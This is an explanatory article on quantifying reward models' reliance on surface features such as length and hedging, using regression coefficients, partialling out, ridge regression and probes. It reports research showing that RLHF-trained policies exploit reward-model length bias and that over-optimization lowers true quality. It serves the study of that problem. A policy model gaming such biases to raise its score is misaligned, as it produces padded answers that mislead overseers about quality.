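# Measuring how much a reward model relies on a surface feature: regression coefficients and linear probes

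## Reward models, surface features and what "reliance" can mean

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number scoring how good the response is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these scores as a stand-in for human judgment when they train language models to write better answers. The score is meant to track quality, but it may also track surface features, which are easily visible properties of the text such as its length or how often it contains the word "perhaps".

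Researchers measure how much a score depends on such a feature in two main ways. They regress the scores on a list of features and read off the coefficients, or they look for a direction in the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes on the way to a score) that corresponds to the feature. Researchers describe both as measuring "reliance", although the two methods measure different things.

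### How a reward model learns to score

The training data usually consist of comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 such comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. To build the reward model, they took a language model that could already write summaries and added a linear layer that outputs one number. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a language model with an added linear layer is still the most common design.

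The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the scores to the human choices. If responses A and B to the same prompt have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so by the formula the reward model predicts that people would choose A about 82% of the time. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the negative logarithm of their predicted probability. If the annotator chose A, this pair adds 0.20 to the loss. If the annotator chose B, it adds 1.70, and training pushes B's score up relative to A's.

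The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same 82%. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that comparisons therefore leave the scores free to shift by a different amount for each prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt, and nothing to the responses to another, would not change the loss.

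The loss also does not depend on why the annotator chose A. In the test data used in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the chosen response was the longer one in 58% of pairs, so always picking the longer response would match the annotators' choices more often than chance. When training data lean the same way, giving some credit for length lowers the loss, whatever the annotators' reasons were.

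### How developers use the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is *best-of-N selection*. A language model writes N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring response becomes the output. Zhao and colleagues set N to 8; other experiments use 64. The language model does not change. If the reward model adds the same constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt, this does not affect which one is selected.

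In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Too much of this optimization can make the responses worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarizers against the same reward model, optimizing each more strongly than the last. People liked the summaries better after light optimization but liked them less as optimization increased, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

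The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally the language model before reinforcement learning. The training objective is the average score minus a penalty weight, β, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' probabilities over responses. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical and large when the trained model gives high probability to responses that were very unlikely under the reference model. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty partly to keep the summaries varied and partly to keep them similar to those the reward model had seen in training. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty in 2026.

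The best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by exp(score/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. A's 1.5-point lead over B therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by about 4.5 when β is 1, and by about 20 when β is 0.5. The size of the gaps between scores matters in reinforcement learning, whereas best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores.

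### Surface features, and where one measures them

A *surface feature* is a measurable attribute of a response's form or tone. Lamparth and colleagues treat it as a function that assigns a number to each prompt and response. Many are easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and markers for bold text, among other features.

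Length and hedging are the two features that come up most often here. Length is a plain count of characters, words or tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Hedging means expressing uncertainty, and someone has to decide what qualifies. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) counts hedge words, while *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) puts a fixed phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer.

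Hedging and length also tend to occur together, and with other features. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, the original reward model's preferences had a rank correlation of 0.07 with hedging and 0.34 with length. The researchers then trained a version on pairs in which the chosen response was politer and contained 37% more hedges, and the correlation with hedging rose to 0.26. But the politer responses were also 29% longer, and 41% of them contained an exclamation mark, while none of the rejected responses did. The higher correlation could come from the hedges, the length, the exclamation marks or the politeness itself.

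A *feature set* is the list of features that an analyst enters together in one regression. The choice of features matters. For example, hedging adds words, so if a reward model scores longer responses higher and the feature set omits length, the model will also seem to reward hedging somewhat.

The *audit distribution* is the set of prompts and responses on which the analyst measures reliance. It may be a public set of preference pairs, such as the 74,508 pairs for which *Patterning in Practice* (2026) computed a list of surface features, or a sample of responses from the reference model. The choice limits what the result can show. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose human-written summary had between 24 and 48 tokens, and a measurement on summaries of that length would be a poor guide to how the same reward model treats a 500-token answer. Lamparth and colleagues therefore define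 linear reliance as a statistic of the reward, the feature set and the audit distribution together, so its value for the same reward model can change with the responses used.

### How researchers noticed length bias

Stiennon and colleagues (2020) found that their models wrote longer summaries after training with human feedback, and that length differences explained about a third of the gap in human preference between the largest model with this training and the same model without it. They also tested their reward models on summaries that annotators had improved with small edits. The larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the edit shortened the summary, the rates fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), annotators were asked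 to judge each summary by how well it used its own length, and length then had no significant effect on their judgments of quality.

The problem turned out to be much larger as chat models spread. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plotted the scores of 4,000 responses against their lengths and found a strong correlation. Singhal and Xu (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, showed in three settings that most of the rise in reward during RLHF came from longer outputs. Replacing the reward model with a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF. This casts doubt on the evaluations as well as the reward models, since the judges who measured the improvement must have liked longer answers too. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), all ten reward models tested scored detailed answers above the originals and concise answers below them. But detailed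 answers also contain more information, so this comparison does not isolate length.

Zhao and colleagues still call length bias a particularly prevalent problem, and Fein and colleagues found significant length effects in all five reward models they examined, although several of the newer ones penalize long answers instead of favoring them. Almost all of the models also penalize hedging. Adding an expression of uncertainty to the correct answer reduced the five models' accuracy at scoring it above an incorrect answer by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

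### Four questions under one word

Someone who asks whether a reward model relies on length may want to know any of the following:

- Does the reward vary with length across the audit distribution?
- Would the reward change if the length changed and everything else stayed the same?
- Does the model represent length in its activations, and does the score depend on that representation?
- If a developer optimizes a language model against this reward, will its answers get longer?

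Answering yes to one of these questions does not answer the others. Reward can vary with length only because the longer answers in the data are more complete. A reward model that responded only to completeness would show the same pattern. A regression coefficient describes this kind of variation, after adjusting for the other features in the regression.

Measuring how length alone affects the reward requires pairs of responses that differ only in length. A *counterfactual rewrite* is an attempt to make such a pair by changing one attribute of a response and keeping the rest. This is fairly easy for hedging, because one can add a phrase at the front. Length is harder to isolate, because making an answer three times as long requires adding content.

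A reward model's score is usually a weighted sum of its final activations. A direction in those activations may track length very closely and still contribute nothing to the score, if the weights cancel along it. A linear probe that finds such a direction therefore shows only that the information is present. Testing whether the score depends on that direction requires deleting it and checking whether the scores change.

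The effect of optimization depends on more than the reward model. If the reference model never hedges, best-of-N selection cannot produce hedged answers, however much the reward model favors them. Changing another part of the objective can also change how strongly a feature appears in the responses. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a fixed reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token. As they raised the penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, and the confidence that the model stated in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Without the penalty, stated confidence stayed at its original level. Because the reward model was the same in every run, measuring any credit it gave for sounding confident could not, alone, have predicted this difference.

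Different ways of measuring reliance on length can give very different answers for the same reward model, as Fein and colleagues' results for a model they call AllenAI-Llama-8B show. On RewardBench2, a benchmark with varied prompts, the model's scores had a rank correlation of +0.369 with response length, so longer responses tended to score higher. On school mathematics problems, the model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one 81.2% of the time. The researchers then had a language model rewrite the correct solutions to be much wordier, raising their average length from 171 words to 477. This made the correct solutions do worse, and the figure fell to 56.2%. When the researchers deleted a direction for verbosity from the reward model's activations, the figure for the wordy solutions recovered to 75.5%, which is good evidence that the score had depended on something along that direction.

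For optimization, they drew 64 responses to each of a set of general instructions, as one would for best-of-N selection. The correlation between score and length among responses to the same instruction averaged −0.061. A developer who had seen only the +0.369 would expect selection to favor long answers, but for these candidates there was only a very slight tendency to favor shorter ones.

The benchmark, the mathematics problems and the instructions are three different audit distributions, which explains some of this disagreement but not all of it. When the researchers sampled 64 ordinary solutions to each mathematics problem, the average correlation within a problem was only +0.030, although wordy rewrites had caused a drop of 25 percentage points on the same kind of problem. The rewrites were far longer than the ordinary solutions and added explanation and context, so padding that ordinary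 solutions seldom contain may have affected the reward model's scores.

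## The coefficient of the best linear approximation

A correlation between reward and length mixes any credit for length with credit for whatever else long answers tend to contain, such as explanation, headings and caveats. Regression can separate the included features from one another, but not from anything the analyst left out.

### Finding the best weights

Suppose the feature set has $K$ features. A response to some prompt has the feature values $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$, and the reward model gives it the score $r$. The analyst looks for weights $b_1, \dots, b_K$ that bring the weighted sum $b_1\phi_1 + \dots + b_K\phi_K$ as close as possible to $r$ across the audit distribution. The usual measure of closeness is the mean squared error,

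$$\mathcal{L}(b) = E\left[(r - b^\top \Phi)^2\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the column of feature values, $b$ is the column of weights and $E$ is the average over the audit distribution. Multiplying out the square gives

$$\mathcal{L}(b) = E[r^2] - 2\,b^\top E[\Phi r] + b^\top E[\Phi\Phi^\top]\,b.$$

This function is shaped like a bowl, and at its lowest point all its slopes are zero. Setting the slopes to zero gives $E[\Phi\Phi^\top]\,b = E[\Phi r]$, and the solution is

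$$g = \left(E[\Phi\Phi^\top]\right)^{-1} E[\Phi r].$$

Lamparth and colleagues define the linear reliance of a reward on a feature set as this vector. Each entry is the *reliance coefficient* of one feature.

The vector $E[\Phi r]$ contains the average product of each feature and the reward. The Gram matrix $E[\Phi\Phi^\top]$ contains the average product of every pair of features, which measures how much they overlap. Multiplying the vector by the inverse of this matrix corrects for the overlap. Otherwise, two features that usually occur together would both get full credit for the same rise in reward.

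A coefficient is measured in points of reward per unit of the feature. If length is measured in hundreds of tokens and its coefficient is 0.4, the approximation rises by 0.4 for every extra 100 tokens, with the other features held fixed. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response with a reward 0.4 higher than another's has a predicted chance of about 60% of being preferred.

### What remains in the residual

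The residual $e = r - g^\top\Phi$ is the part of the reward that the weighted sum misses. When the weights minimize the mean squared error, $E[\phi_i e] = 0$ for every feature. If the feature set includes a constant, or the features have mean zero, this means the residual is uncorrelated with every feature.

The residual may still depend on the features. Suppose that short, medium and long answers are equally common, coded as −1, 0 and 1, and that the reward model gives them rewards of 0, 1 and 0. The best straight line is flat at 1/3, so length has a coefficient of zero even though it alone determines the reward. Length also determines the residual, which is −1/3 for short and long answers and +2/3 for medium ones.

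Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, splits the mean squared error into two parts. The first comes from the gap between the weighted sum and the average reward at each combination of feature values, which is large when the reward is nonlinear in the features, as in this example. The second comes from variation in reward among responses with identical feature values. The weights don't affect the second part, so minimizing the total error also minimizes the first. The vector $g$ therefore gives the best linear approximation to the average reward at each combination of feature values, as well as to the reward itself.

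A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so the residual, the variation left over after the regression, comes from other properties of the text. For example, two answers with equal length and equal hedging may get different scores because one of them is correct, and that difference goes into the residual. In many textbook regressions, the residual is instead noise, such as measurement error.

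### A projection, with no linear model behind it

The definition of $g$ does not assume that the outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus noise. Introductory courses often begin with that assumption, but it is almost certainly false for a reward model built from a large neural network. The derivation used only averages of products, and Ding notes that splitting an outcome into a weighted sum and a residual in this way requires no modeling assumption. *A Duality of the F Distribution* (2026) likewise treats regression coefficients as the coefficients of a projection, whether or not a linear model connects the features to the outcome.

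The word "projection" comes from geometry. We can treat the reward and each feature as vectors, with the average product $E[uv]$ as the dot product. The weighted sums of the features form a flat surface, and the best approximation is the point on that surface closest to the reward. The residual is the perpendicular from the surface to the reward.

An analyst can compute the coefficients for any reward model without first establishing how it works, but features the reward model ignores can then have nonzero coefficients. Long responses contain more instances of the letter "e" than short ones. If the reward rises with length and the only feature is a count of that letter, the count will have a positive coefficient. For this reason, *Models as Approximations I* (2014) argues for reinterpreting slopes as properties of the best linear approximation, and not as parameters of a true model.

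If the reward is a weighted sum of the features in the set, the regression recovers the weights exactly. This holds for any audit distribution on which the Gram matrix is invertible, and Lamparth and colleagues verify it for a constructed reward with three features. For other rewards, the coefficients generally also depend on the distribution of the feature values, as *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) stresses.

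### The missing intercept

Most regression software adds an intercept, a constant term that lets the fitted line cross the vertical axis at any height. Lamparth and colleagues' definition has no intercept unless the analyst includes a feature that equals 1 for every response. Without that feature, the approximation must be zero whenever all the features are zero.

Leaving out the intercept can give a feature a large coefficient even when it has no effect on the reward. Suppose a reward model gives every response a score of 3, and that length, in hundreds of tokens, has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The average of length times reward is 6, and the average of length squared is $2^2 + 0.5^2 = 4.25$. Without an intercept, the coefficient of length is 6/4.25, or about 1.41, because a line through the origin has to slope upward to get close to 3. With an intercept, the constant's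 coefficient is 3 and the coefficient of length is 0.

Leaving out the constant also affects the residual. In this example, the residual's average product with length is zero, as the definition requires, but its mean is about 0.18 and it is negatively correlated with length. Including a constant would make its mean and its correlation with each feature zero, which otherwise happens only in special cases.

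Including an intercept matters especially for reward models because the zero point of their scores is arbitrary. Subtracting 3 from every score in the example changes the coefficient computed without an intercept from 1.41 to 0. An intercept absorbs a shift that is the same for every score, but not shifts that differ from prompt to prompt.

An equivalent remedy is to center the features by subtracting each one's average over the audit distribution. Ding shows that the coefficients of centered features are the same with or without an intercept. The Gram matrix then consists of variances and covariances, and $E[\Phi r]$ consists of the features' covariances with the reward. Lamparth and colleagues work out their theory in closed-form examples whose features already have mean zero, so the problem does not arise there. It does arise with raw counts of tokens or hedge words, which are never negative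 and so have positive means.

### Length and hedging together

A small example shows how far a coefficient can depart from a correlation. Take two features, length $L$ and hedging $H$, and standardize them, so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let their correlation be 0.5, since hedging adds words and long answers have more room for caveats. Let the covariance with the reward be 0.5 for length and 0.1 for hedging. The condition for the best weights then becomes a pair of equations:

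$$g_L + 0.5\,g_H = 0.5$$

$$0.5\,g_L + g_H = 0.1$$

Half of the first equation is $0.5\,g_L + 0.25\,g_H = 0.25$. Subtracting it from the second leaves $0.75\,g_H = -0.15$, so $g_H = -0.2$, and substituting back gives $g_L = 0.6$.

Hedging is positively correlated with the reward but has a negative coefficient. Responses that hedge more score slightly higher on average, but they are also longer. The best linear prediction for a response one standard deviation above the mean in hedging is that its length is half a standard deviation above the mean. The extra length adds $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ points and the hedging subtracts 0.2, which leaves the small positive covariance of 0.1. An analyst who saw only the correlation might try to make the reward model reward hedging less, even though hedging's coefficient is already negative.

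### Partialling out

The coefficient of hedging can also come from a regression with a single feature, provided that the analyst first removes from hedging the part that length predicts. The best linear prediction of hedging from length is $0.5L$, which leaves

$$\tilde{H} = H - 0.5L.$$

The variable $\tilde{H}$ measures how much more or less a response hedges than is typical for its length. A response two standard deviations above the mean in length is typically one standard deviation above the mean in hedging. If its hedging is only half a standard deviation above the mean, then $\tilde{H} = -0.5$, and it counts as hedging little for its length, even though it hedges more than the average response.

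The variance of $\tilde{H}$ is $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$, and its covariance with the reward is $0.1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = -0.15$. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the slope of the reward on $\tilde{H}$, −0.2, which is the coefficient from the full regression. The same steps for length give a coefficient of $0.45/0.75 = 0.6$.

The agreement is an instance of the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, named for papers from 1933 and 1963. According to *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020), statisticians have known the result since Yule's work of 1907, and it follows from linear algebra alone, without assumptions about how the data arose. For any number of features, each coefficient depends only on the part of its feature that the others do not linearly predict.

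Removing length from both the reward and the hedging feature gives the same coefficient as removing it from the feature alone, but removing it only from the reward gives a different one. Suppose the analyst adjusts the scores for length, giving $r - 0.5L$, and regresses them on the original hedging feature. The covariance is $0.1 - 0.25 = -0.15$ and the variance of $H$ is 1, so the slope is −0.15 rather than −0.2. Ding makes the general point that the feature is what needs adjusting. When features are correlated, correcting a reward for length and then looking for other biases in the corrected scores gives different numbers than a joint regression does.

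People often describe such a coefficient as the effect of hedging "holding length constant". Ding warns against taking the phrase too literally, because algebra alone cannot hold anything constant. The regression compares different existing responses, not the same response before and after an edit, so whether its coefficient matches the effect of an edit depends on further assumptions.

The meaning of a coefficient also depends on which other features are included. Suppose the best approximation is 0.010 points for each word in the response minus 0.005 for each hedge word. With the total number of words fixed, an additional hedge word must replace another word, which lowers the predicted reward by 0.005. Now suppose the analyst uses the number of *other* words instead of the total. With that number fixed, adding a hedge word makes the response longer, so the coefficient of hedging becomes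 $0.010 - 0.005 = +0.005$. The approximation and the coefficient of length are unchanged, but the coefficient of hedging has changed sign. A report that a reward model penalizes hedging "after controlling for length" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether hedge words count toward the length.

### Leaving a feature out

When an analyst leaves length out of the example, hedging's coefficient changes from −0.2 to 0.1. The size of the change follows from the full decomposition,

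$$r = g_L L + g_H H + e.$$

With centered features, the coefficient of hedging on its own is its covariance with the reward divided by its variance. Inserting the decomposition gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(H, r)}{\mathrm{var}(H)} = g_H + g_L\,\frac{\mathrm{cov}(H, L)}{\mathrm{var}(H)},$$

because $H$ and the residual $e$ are uncorrelated. The last fraction is the slope of length on hedging, here 0.5, so the result is $-0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. Leaving out hedging instead gives length a coefficient of $0.6 + (-0.2) \times 0.5 = 0.5$. In general, a feature that stays in the regression picks up the coefficient of the omitted feature multiplied by the slope of the omitted feature on the one that stays. When several features stay, that slope comes from regressing the omitted feature on all of them.

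Omitting a feature leaves the other coefficients unchanged if its own coefficient is zero or if it is uncorrelated with all the features that stay. Otherwise the remaining coefficients can rise, fall or switch sign. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician David Cox called the formula for this change Cochran's formula, and econometricians call it the omitted variable bias formula.

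The word "bias" fits when the longer regression is the target and the shorter one is a poor substitute. It fits reliance coefficients less clearly, because Lamparth and colleagues treat the feature set as part of what defines the statistic. The coefficient of 0.1 is correct when hedging is the only feature, and −0.2 is correct when length is also included. Both are hard to interpret unless the report also lists which other features were in the regression.

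The most important omitted variable is usually quality, because a set of surface features does not include whether an answer is correct or complete. Suppose a reward model's score is standardized completeness, and completeness has a correlation of 0.6 with length. Regressing the score on standardized length alone gives length a coefficient of 0.6. If the analyst could measure completeness and add it to the regression, the coefficient of length would fall to zero.

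Analysts can rarely measure completeness, but they can use the formula to work out how strong its omitted influence would have to be. Completeness would account for all of the 0.6 length coefficient in the length-and-hedging example if its own coefficient, multiplied by its slope on length when it is regressed on length and hedging, equaled 0.6. This would be true, for example, if the coefficient were 1.2 and the slope 0.5. Analysts have to use their knowledge of the responses to judge whether such values are plausible, because the regression can't show this. Ding notes that statisticians call this sensitivity analysis.

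### Near-duplicate features

The formula for $g$ requires the Gram matrix to be invertible. Lamparth and colleagues explicitly assume this and call it non-degeneracy. Features may be correlated, as length, politeness and hedging usually are, but none may be an exact weighted sum of the others on the audit distribution.

An analyst can break this rule without noticing. Including length in both tokens and hundreds of tokens breaks it, because they are the same feature in different units. Including the total number of words, the number of hedge words and the number of other words also breaks it, because the last two add up to the first. A feature that never occurs breaks it too. If no response in the audit distribution hedges, the hedging feature is always zero and its coefficient is undefined rather than zero.

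When features are exact duplicates, many sets of weights fit equally well, and only the sum of the duplicates' weights is determined. For example, if the coefficient of length is 0.6 and the analyst enters length twice, the two weights could be 0.6 and 0, 0.3 and 0.3, or 5 and −4.4.

Near-duplicate features satisfy the assumption but cause a similar problem. For example, standardized word count and character count might have a correlation of 0.98. If both have a covariance of 0.50 with the reward, each gets a coefficient of about 0.25. If another sample of responses gives covariances of 0.51 for words and 0.49 for characters, the coefficients become about 0.75 and −0.25. Each covariance has changed by only 0.01, but a careless reader would now conclude that the reward model favors words and penalizes characters. The sum of the coefficients is about 0.505 in both samples.

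The variance inflation factor measures how serious this is. For feature $j$ it equals

$$\frac{1}{1 - R_j^2},$$

where $R_j^2$ is the share of that feature's variance that the other features linearly explain. Ding derives it for a regression in which the feature values are fixed and the outcome contains noise of constant variance. The sampling variance of a coefficient is then its variance in a regression on that feature alone, multiplied by the factor. For length and hedging, with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is only 1.33. For words and characters it is about 25, so an analyst would need roughly 25 times as many responses to estimate either coefficient with the precision of a one-feature regression. Scores from a reward model do not contain noise of this kind, but drawing a random sample of responses can have a similar effect. Adding a feature does not always reduce precision, because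 a feature that explains much of the remaining variation in the reward also shrinks the residual.

A common remedy is *ridge regression*, which adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights to the mean squared error. The solution becomes

$$g_\lambda = \left(E[\Phi\Phi^\top] + \lambda I\right)^{-1} E[\Phi r],$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse exists for every positive $\lambda$, even with exact duplicates. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the coefficients of words and characters are 0.24 and 0.24 in one sample and 0.32 and 0.16 in the other, which is far more stable than before. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reading one version of their coefficient, which compares responses to the same prompt, as a ridge estimate when features are nearly collinear or when a model has learned them from data.

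The ridge coefficients are more stable, but they are no longer those of the best linear approximation. In the length-and-hedging example, $\lambda = 0.1$ shrinks 0.6 to 0.52 and −0.2 to about −0.15. When $\lambda$ is above 1.5, the coefficient of hedging becomes positive. A large penalty outweighs the correlations between the features, so each coefficient takes the sign of its feature's covariance with the reward. A ridge analysis should therefore report $\lambda$. The result also depends on the units of the features, because the penalty applies equally to all the weights, so analysts usually standardize the features first.

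It is often simpler to keep only one of the near-duplicate features, or to combine them into one. This loses little information that people need, since few need to know whether a reward model favors more words or more characters.

### Correlation and the share of variance explained

A plain correlation has no units and lies between −1 and 1. With one feature and an intercept, the coefficient equals the correlation times the standard deviation of the reward, divided by the standard deviation of the feature, so the coefficient and the correlation have the same sign. With more features, they can have opposite signs, as they do for hedging. When adjusting for other variables reverses the sign of a correlation, statisticians call it Simpson's paradox.

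The share of variance explained, written $R^2$, describes the feature set as a whole. It is the variance of the weighted sum divided by the variance of the reward. If the reward in the length-and-hedging example has variance 1, then

$$R^2 = 0.6 \times 0.5 + (-0.2) \times 0.1 = 0.28.$$

Because length and hedging are correlated, there is no single way to divide this 28% between them. Length alone explains 25% and hedging alone explains 1%, which adds up to only 26%. Adding hedging to a regression that already contains length raises the explained share by 3 points, while adding length to one that already contains hedging raises it by 27. These increases add up to 30 points.

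| In the example, with reward variance 1 | Length | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the reward | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Coefficient with both features in the set | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Partial correlation | 0.52 | −0.20 |
| Variance explained alone | 25% | 1% |
| Variance added to the other feature | 27% | 3% |

The partial correlation in the table is the correlation between the reward and a feature after regressing the other feature out of both. It always has the same sign as the coefficient, but it has no units. Hedging's partial correlation happens to equal its coefficient with the numbers chosen here.

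Now suppose the reward also depends strongly on correctness, which is unrelated to length and hedging, and that this raises the variance of the reward from 1 to 4. The covariances do not change, so the coefficients are still 0.6 and −0.2, but the correlations fall by half, to 0.25 and 0.05, and $R^2$ falls to 7%. An answer one standard deviation longer still gains 0.6 points in the approximation. A low $R^2$ therefore does not show that a reward model rewards length only slightly, because the score may vary a lot for other reasons.

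Doubling every score, by contrast, doubles the coefficients and leaves the correlations and $R^2$ unchanged. The coefficients, unlike the correlations, therefore depend on the size of the gaps between scores, which matters in reinforcement learning. However, comparing coefficients between reward models requires putting their scores on a common scale.

Many published figures are plain correlations, not adjusted for other features. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* reports rank correlations of 0.07 for hedging and 0.34 for length. If these were ordinary correlations between standardized variables, hedging's coefficient in a regression that also includes length would have the same sign as $0.07 - 0.34\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between hedging and length. The coefficient would be negative for any $\rho$ above about 0.21.

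## Curved rewards and the choice of distribution

In the example, the coefficients of 0.6 for length and −0.2 for hedging apply only to one set of responses. The same reward model can have different coefficients on other responses. One common reason is that the reward is not a linear function of the features.

### When the coefficients stay the same

Regression recovers the weights of an exactly linear reward, $r = c^\top\Phi$, from any set of responses with an invertible Gram matrix, because the averages in the formula cancel:

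$$g = \left(E[\Phi\Phi^\top]\right)^{-1}E[\Phi\Phi^\top c] = \left(E[\Phi\Phi^\top]\right)^{-1}E[\Phi\Phi^\top]\,c = c.$$

A curved reward has no such guarantee. Consider a regression on length with an intercept, and an audit distribution in which half the responses have length $a$ and half have length $b$. The best line passes through the average reward $\mu$ at each length, so its slope is

$$\frac{\mu(b) - \mu(a)}{b - a}.$$

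If this slope were the same for every pair of lengths, all the average rewards would lie on one straight line. A curved reward must therefore give different slopes for at least two audit distributions.

*Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) states the general result. For a given average outcome at each combination of feature values, the coefficients depend on how the features are distributed if and only if that average is nonlinear in the features. The paper builds on White's *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions* (1980), which treated the outcome as an unknown function of the features plus noise. Introductory courses rarely cover the coefficients' dependence on the feature distribution because, as *Assumption Lean Regression* notes, common practice treats the feature values as fixed and so leaves no role for their distribution.

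Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) turn the result into a definition in a sequel, *Models as Approximations — Part II*. They call a coefficient well-specified if it does not depend on the distribution of the features, an ideal they think real data never fully meet. Two analysts can therefore study the same reward model with the same features on different sets of responses, get different coefficients and both be right. Comparing the average length and hedging of their responses may not explain the difference, because how the features occur together also matters.

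The guarantee for linear rewards does not hold for ridge regression. If the true weight of length is 0.4 and the penalty $\lambda$ is 0.1, the ridge coefficient of centered length is 0.36 when length has variance 1 and 0.29 when it has variance 0.25. Buja and colleagues show that the shrinkage is the same for all distributions only if the penalty is proportional to the Gram matrix.

A reward model's length coefficient can also differ between two audit distributions because the average reward at a given length differs between them, so a difference in coefficients doesn't prove that the reward is curved. For example, if the score depends only on completeness, the coefficient could be 0.6 in a collection of essays, where longer answers are more complete, and 0 in a collection of padded answers, without any curvature.

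### The coefficient as an average slope

When the features have a normal (Gaussian) distribution and the regression has an intercept, the coefficient is the average slope of the reward over the audit distribution.

For one feature $X$ with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the proof uses the fact that the normal density $p$ satisfies $p'(x) = -(x-m)\,p(x)/v$. The covariance of the feature with the reward is then

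$$E[(X-m)\,r(X)] = -v\int r(x)\,p'(x)\,dx = v\int r'(x)\,p(x)\,dx = v\,E[r'(X)],$$

where the middle step is integration by parts. Dividing by the variance leaves $E[r'(X)]$. Statisticians call this Stein's lemma. It requires a reward that is smooth and does not grow too fast. With several jointly normal features, each coefficient is the average slope in the direction of its own feature, with the others held fixed. If the reward also depends on things outside the feature set, the lemma applies to the average reward at each combination of feature values.

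Response lengths and hedge-word counts are not normally distributed, since they cannot be negative and often have a long tail. With one feature and an intercept, the coefficient is still a weighted average of the slopes at different lengths, but the weights no longer match how common each length is. Buja and colleagues describe the coefficient as an average of the slopes of the lines between every pair of responses, weighted by the squared difference in length. A pair 400 tokens apart counts 16 times as much as a pair 100 tokens apart, so a few very long responses can largely determine the coefficient.

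### A reward that peaks at 300 tokens

Suppose a reward model likes answers of about 300 tokens and dislikes anything much shorter or longer. With length $L$ in hundreds of tokens, let the reward be

$$R = -(L-3)^2.$$

Write $L = m + u$, where $m$ is the mean length and $u$ is the deviation from it. Then

$$R = -(m-3)^2 - 2(m-3)\,u - u^2.$$

If the lengths are symmetric around their mean, $u^2$ is uncorrelated with $u$, so the slope of the regression line is $-2(m-3) = 2(3-m)$. This slope depends only on the mean length $m$, as three small audit sets show.

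| Lengths in the audit set (tokens) | Rewards | Coefficient of length | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 100, 150 | −6.25, −4, −2.25 | +4 | 99% |
| 250, 300, 350 | −0.25, 0, −0.25 | 0 | 0% |
| 450, 500, 550 | −2.25, −4, −6.25 | −4 | 99% |

An analyst who fits a line to short answers would conclude that the reward model strongly favors length, while one who fits a line to long answers would conclude that it strongly penalizes length. The line fits almost perfectly in both cases, so a high share of variance explained is not evidence that a coefficient will hold for other responses. Buja and colleagues point out that a straight line generally fits better over a narrow range, because a short piece of a curve is nearly straight.

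The coefficient of zero is the most misleading of the three. Combining all nine responses into one audit set also gives zero, even though the reward is 4 points higher at 300 tokens than at 100. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference corresponds to a predicted 98% chance that people prefer the 300-token answer. A zero coefficient can mean that the reward doesn't change with length, or that its rises and falls cancel on the responses in the audit set.

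The cancellation at 300 tokens also depends on the length distribution being symmetric. For a skewed distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ and skewness $\gamma$, the slope is $2(3-m) - \gamma\sigma$. If the lengths average 300 tokens with a standard deviation of 150 and a skewness of 1, the slope is −1.5, because the long tail lies past the peak, where the reward falls as length increases.

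A correction based on one audit set can make the reward depend more strongly on length in other answers. Subtracting $4L$ from the reward would remove the slope found among the short answers, but it would also move the peak from 300 tokens to 100. Around 500 tokens, the slope would change from −4 to −8.

### Moving only the mean

Lamparth and colleagues demonstrate the same effect with three normally distributed features. Their reward is

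$$\tilde{R} = \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \phi_3 + \phi_1^2,$$

and the feature set contains $\phi_1$, $\phi_2$ and $\phi_3$ but not the square. They keep the reward, the variances and the correlations fixed and change only the mean of $\phi_1$ in the audit distribution. When the mean is 0, the coefficient of $\phi_1$ is 1.0. When the mean is −1.5, it is −1.399.

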